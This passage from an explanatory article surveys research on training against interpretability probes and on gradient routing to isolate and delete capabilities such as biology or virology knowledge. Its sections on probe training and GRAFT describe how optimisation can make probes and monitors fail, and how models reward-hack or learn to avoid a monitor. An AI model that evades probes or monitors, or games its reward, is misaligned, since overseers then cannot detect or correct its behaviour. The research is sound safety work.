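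Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, argues the opposite in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026). He says that a single reward or preference label discards most of what an expert could say about an answer, and that interpretability could direct this feedback to the relevant parts of the model. He accepts that simply training against a probe makes the probe fail. He offers as a better approach a method for reducing false statements, in which a probe on a frozen copy of the model supplied the reward. He says that the method kept working over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could still detect false statements in the trained model. Prasad and colleagues published this kind of method in *Features as Rewards* (2026).

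Fel and colleagues found that Mowshowitz's prediction was right when the gradient passed through the probe. By the end of one long run on Mistral, the original probe ranked harmful answers below safe ones more often than not. McGrath's alternative did much better, since probes generally kept most of their accuracy when training used only their scores. But Fel and colleagues tested small models and known behaviours, and they leave open whether the results hold for the largest models and training runs.

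In *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training*, Neel Nanda (2026) argues that all training optimizes an imperfect measure of what developers want, and that only experiments can show whether internal measures are more fragile than others. He asks, among other questions, whether a new probe still works after a model is trained against a frozen one, and how much harder a probe is to break when gradients don't pass through it. Fel and colleagues give encouraging early answers to both. Their results are also evidence against one commenter's guess, on Nanda's post, that reinforcement learning would defeat more probes than a direct gradient would.

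Nanda is more worried about retraining a probe regularly during training, because this could produce models that are hard to probe at all. The toy network with frequent refreshes is evidence for this concern. Developers might do it anyway, because refreshing the direction made the penalty work better in the bird experiment.

McGrath suggests training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another. This would work only if the two sets fail independently, and a second probe of the same kind may fail along with the first. Training Mistral with a gradient passed through a probe on layer 19 also made the original probes on other layers less accurate, from about layer 6 onwards. New linear probes still worked on all of these layers, but the researchers could train them only because they had labelled examples.

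Another commenter objected that developers will probably adopt any technique that seems to work unless someone has already proved that it damages monitoring. Nanda replied that outside researchers could easily demonstrate such damage. He also doubts that interpretability is reliable enough yet to serve as a final test, and says he doesn't trust any current lie detector. If he is right, training on today's probes puts less at risk than Mowshowitz fears, but spoiling a probe will do more harm as probes improve.

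## Choosing which parameters an example may change

In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced a way to choose which parts of a network learn from which data. For example, a developer could let biology text change only a small group of hidden units, then delete those units after training to remove the model's knowledge of biology. The method influences hidden units without scoring their activations, so there is no probe that the network could be trained to evade.

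### The masked signal

The forward pass is the same as usual. In the backward pass, the method multiplies a hidden unit's learning signal by a mask that depends on the kind of data. If mᵢ is the mask for unit i, the backward recursion becomes

δᵢ = mᵢ f′(xᵢ) Σⱼ wⱼᵢ δⱼ

A mask of 1 leaves the signal unchanged and a mask of 0 blocks it. A programmer can do this by replacing the unit's activation yᵢ with

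mᵢ yᵢ + (1 − mᵢ) stop-gradient(yᵢ)

which has the same value as yᵢ but passes back only a fraction mᵢ of the signal.

Suppose ordinary text should train hidden unit 1 and biology text should train hidden unit 2. Both units are linear, with an input of 1, an incoming weight of 1 and a weight of 0.5 to a linear output. On a biology example with a target of 2, the output is 1 and its signal is −1. The mask is 0 for unit 1 and 1 for unit 2. (An ordinary example would reverse them.) One step at a learning rate of 0.1 gives these results:

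| | No mask | Mask on unit 1's activation | Mask on unit 1's parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1's incoming and outgoing weights | 1.05, 0.6 | 1, 0.6 | 1, 0.5 |
| Unit 2's incoming and outgoing weights | 1.05, 0.6 | 1.05, 0.6 | 1.05, 0.6 |
| Output | 1.26 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Output after deleting unit 2 | 0.63 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Before the step, the output without unit 2 was 0.5. The mask on unit 1's activation prevents changes to the unit's incoming weight but not to its outgoing weight, whose gradient is the output's signal times unit 1's activation. Deleting unit 2 therefore doesn't remove everything the network learned from the biology example.

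In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) avoid this by masking parameters. They compute every gradient normally, then discard the gradients for parameters that the example is not allowed to change. Lower layers also still receive the full gradient signal, whereas a mask on an activation removes that unit's contribution to it.

Neither kind of mask gives unit 2 a target. As in ordinary backpropagation, the same activation leads to the same update whether the unit responds to species names or document length.

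### Splitting digits and finding California

To test whether routing could separate information, Cloud and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, on handwritten digits. It compressed each image into 32 numbers. The digits 0 to 4 could train only the top 16 numbers, and the digits 5 to 9 only the bottom 16. The researchers then trained a separate decoder to reconstruct every digit from the bottom 16 numbers alone. Its average error per pixel was 0.08 for the digits 5 to 9 and 0.32 for the digits 0 to 4. For the digits 0 to 4, it produced nearly the same image each time.

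This split also required a penalty on the size of the encoding. An ordinary autoencoder trained without the penalty on only the digits 5 to 9 reconstructed the digits 0 to 4 equally well, because the same strokes appear in both groups. Controlling which examples train a region therefore doesn't ensure that the region represents only those examples. The method also split the encoding of a photograph classifier, but the classifier's accuracy fell significantly.

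The researchers routed the signal for predicting the word "California" to a single number in the residual stream of a language model with 303 million parameters. After training, the words most closely aligned with that number included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which the researchers had not routed. When they changed this number while the model wrote, four of five sample texts mentioned California, compared with none of five without the change.

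### Deleting a region

To remove a capability, Cloud and colleagues added 64 hidden units to each of five layers in a model with 28 million parameters. They trained it on children's stories and routed words typical of stories about trees and forests to the new units. For the most typical words, a negative mask on the original units in those layers pushed them away from predicting those words. After training, the researchers deleted the new units and briefly fine-tuned the model on other stories.

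When some tree stories had no label, this method removed more of the model's ability to predict such stories than did data filtering, which leaves the labelled examples out of training. But the model also got worse at other stories, and its sentences about an oak tree were often broken. A model trained without any tree stories wrote fluently, though in one story it described the oak tree as a shiny character named Bob.

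A larger test used a model with 700 million parameters and routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "DNA". Deleting the region raised the loss by 1.94 on general text and by 1.69 on biology text related to weapons. The researchers repaired the model with 32 steps of training on general text, then retrained it on two of the biology examples. The loss was then 0.03 above its original level on general text and 0.18 above it on the biology text. Most of the initial damage was therefore general and easy to repair, but part of the increase on biology text remained, even when the researchers excluded the 20 routed words from the measurement.

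### An agent with few labels

Cloud and colleagues also trained an agent to move around a small grid containing a diamond and a ghost. They wanted it to reach the diamond, but in some episodes the training program could not identify the square it reached. The agent's input showed which squares the program could identify.

An agent trained on ordinary rewards learned to avoid the ghost when the program could identify it and to go to a nearby ghost when the program couldn't. For gradient routing, the researchers rewarded the agent equally for reaching either square and gave it two subnetworks, with a gate that controlled how much each contributed. When the program identified the square, only the matching subnetwork received a signal, and the gate learned to favour that subnetwork. All other episodes trained both subnetworks. After training, the researchers switched off the ghost subnetwork.

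When 5% of squares were identifiable, this agent performed about as well as agents trained by the other methods with six times as much oversight. It still walked onto the ghost when the ghost was on the shortest path to the diamond. The method also relied on the remaining subnetwork behaving sensibly by itself, which may not happen in a more complex agent.

### Why unlabelled examples can use the same region

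In these experiments, routing some of the relevant examples also affected similar examples without labels, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. They suggest that the labelled examples build useful features in the routed region, and that these features reduce the errors on similar unlabelled examples, so the rest of the network is less likely to learn the same features.

A simple model shows why this matters when only some examples are labelled. Suppose the output on biology examples is c₁ + c₂, where c₁ comes from the general units and c₂ from the routed ones. Both start at 0 and the target is 1. Labelled examples change only c₂, while unlabelled examples change both equally. If half the examples are labelled, c₂ grows twice as fast as c₁, so training ends with c₁ = 1/3 and c₂ = 2/3. Deleting the routed units then leaves a third of the capability. Data filtering would remove the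 labelled half, but the unlabelled half would still raise c₁ to 1.

This works only if the routed units are active on unlabelled examples. DEMix, an earlier method, gives each kind of data its own subnetwork and switches off the others. In the tree-story test, DEMix's deletion step removed nothing unless every tree story had a label.

Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge leaked into the rest of a network. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish, then deleted the region assigned to Spanish. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was unlabeled. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is a leakage of about 0.7% of the unlabeled amount. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

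The reason for the low leakage is less certain than the low leakage itself. Shilov and colleagues found that Spanish text, even with no mask, changed the Spanish region more than the other parameters, relative to their size. But the other parameters got updates of similar size from both languages, so update size can't fully explain the low leakage. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, a 2026 study of reinforcement learning, did not find such a strong separation in exploratory toy experiments.

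### Compared with filtering the data

Shilov and colleagues also trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. They compared parameter masks with two filters, one that removed biology articles and a stricter one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. They converted each final loss into a compute penalty. A penalty of 38%, for example, means an ordinary model could have reached the same loss with 38% less computation.

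| | Biology filter | Strict filter | Masks, then deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on related subjects | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Penalty on general knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5% |
| Retraining steps to recover biology | 325 | 350 | 350 |

The penalty on biology itself was 99% with masks and 95% to 96% with the filters. The filtered models did better than an ordinary model on general knowledge because the saved computation was used to train them on more general text. Masks therefore removed slightly more biology than the strict filter and kept more of the related subjects, but they somewhat reduced performance on everything else.

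Retraining recovered a model's biology knowledge in only 50 steps after RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a trained model's activations on the unwanted subject. The masked model may have resisted retraining partly because its general performance was weaker. Shilov and colleagues also compared it with filtered models that had equal general knowledge. It relearned biology faster than the biology-filtered model at first, then at about the same rate, so some of the knowledge may have been easy to restore.

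Strict masks also make the model poor at biology before the deletion, with a penalty of 85%. This matters if a developer wants to offer the complete model to trusted users. Looser masks reduced that penalty to 30%, but also reduced the penalty after the deletion from 99% to 88%.

### Several removable modules in larger models

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models with a separate removable module for each sensitive subject. Text on a sensitive subject always updated that subject's module, but only sometimes updated the shared parameters. They sometimes trained on ordinary text with a random module switched on, so that the model would work with or without it.

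They trained a model with 800 million parameters on general text and four specialized subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With different modules switched on or off, the model closely matched five models trained on separately filtered data, which would have taken five times as much computation to train. It also worked with all four modules on, although it had never been trained that way.

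With complete labels, the simpler method of training a model on filtered data and then adding a LoRA adapter for each subject did about as well as routing. Routing's advantage was clearest when the researchers hid half the labels. An ordinary model would then need 60% of its training to match the routed model on the removed subjects, but 85% to match either the filtered model or the LoRA one, so the routed model retained less ability in those subjects. Roland and colleagues hid the labels at random, however, and leave open what happens when errors follow a pattern. If a classifier always misses the same kind of virology paper, the module might have nothing similar to learn from.

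The results held from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, though the two largest sizes had only one run each. Larger models fell further behind an ordinary model of the same size on the removed subject, but they were still better at it than smaller models, so a growing gap doesn't mean that a large model is safe.

All these methods require a developer to choose the subjects before training. *Learn to be Unlearned* (2026) proposes grouping the training data automatically by meaning and assigning the groups to separate blocks of parameters.

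### Routing during reinforcement learning

Roland and colleagues did not test whether later training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, would weaken the separation. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* applies routing at that later stage. When a monitor flags an attempt as reward hacking, its method, GRAFT, directs the learning signal from that attempt to an adapter that the developer removes before deployment. Penalizing flagged attempts would instead reward the model for avoiding the monitor.

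GRAFT can still fail to remove the hacking. It can also remove useful skills, perhaps because unflagged attempts train both adapters, so some of those skills end up in the removable one. A developer can detect both problems by removing the adapter, then testing the model and scoring hacking and honest success separately. A developer with several monitors can use some for routing and others for penalties.

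### How failures show

The simplest check is to measure ordinary performance before and after the deletion. A large drop means the region contributed to ordinary performance. To find out whether routing caused the drop, Cloud and colleagues also deleted the added units from a model trained without routing, and this deletion had almost no effect.

Deletion can raise the loss on the removed subject just by making a few relevant words extremely improbable, even if the model keeps the capability. Shilov and colleagues therefore adjusted the model's overall preference for each token before measuring the loss, and checked that the remaining errors were spread across many tokens. Retraining is a stronger test. If the model relearns the capability from a few examples much faster than a model trained on filtered data does, the deletion left much of it in place.

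Some skills may be impossible to separate. Defending a computer system and attacking it require much of the same knowledge, so deleting one would damage the other. Cloud and colleagues suggest that a developer might instead isolate the disposition to attack, meaning the computation that determines whether the model uses the skill. They expect the disposition to be easier to isolate but riskier to delete. The remaining parts would have to handle situations the deleted part used to control, and further training to repair the model could bring the disposition back.
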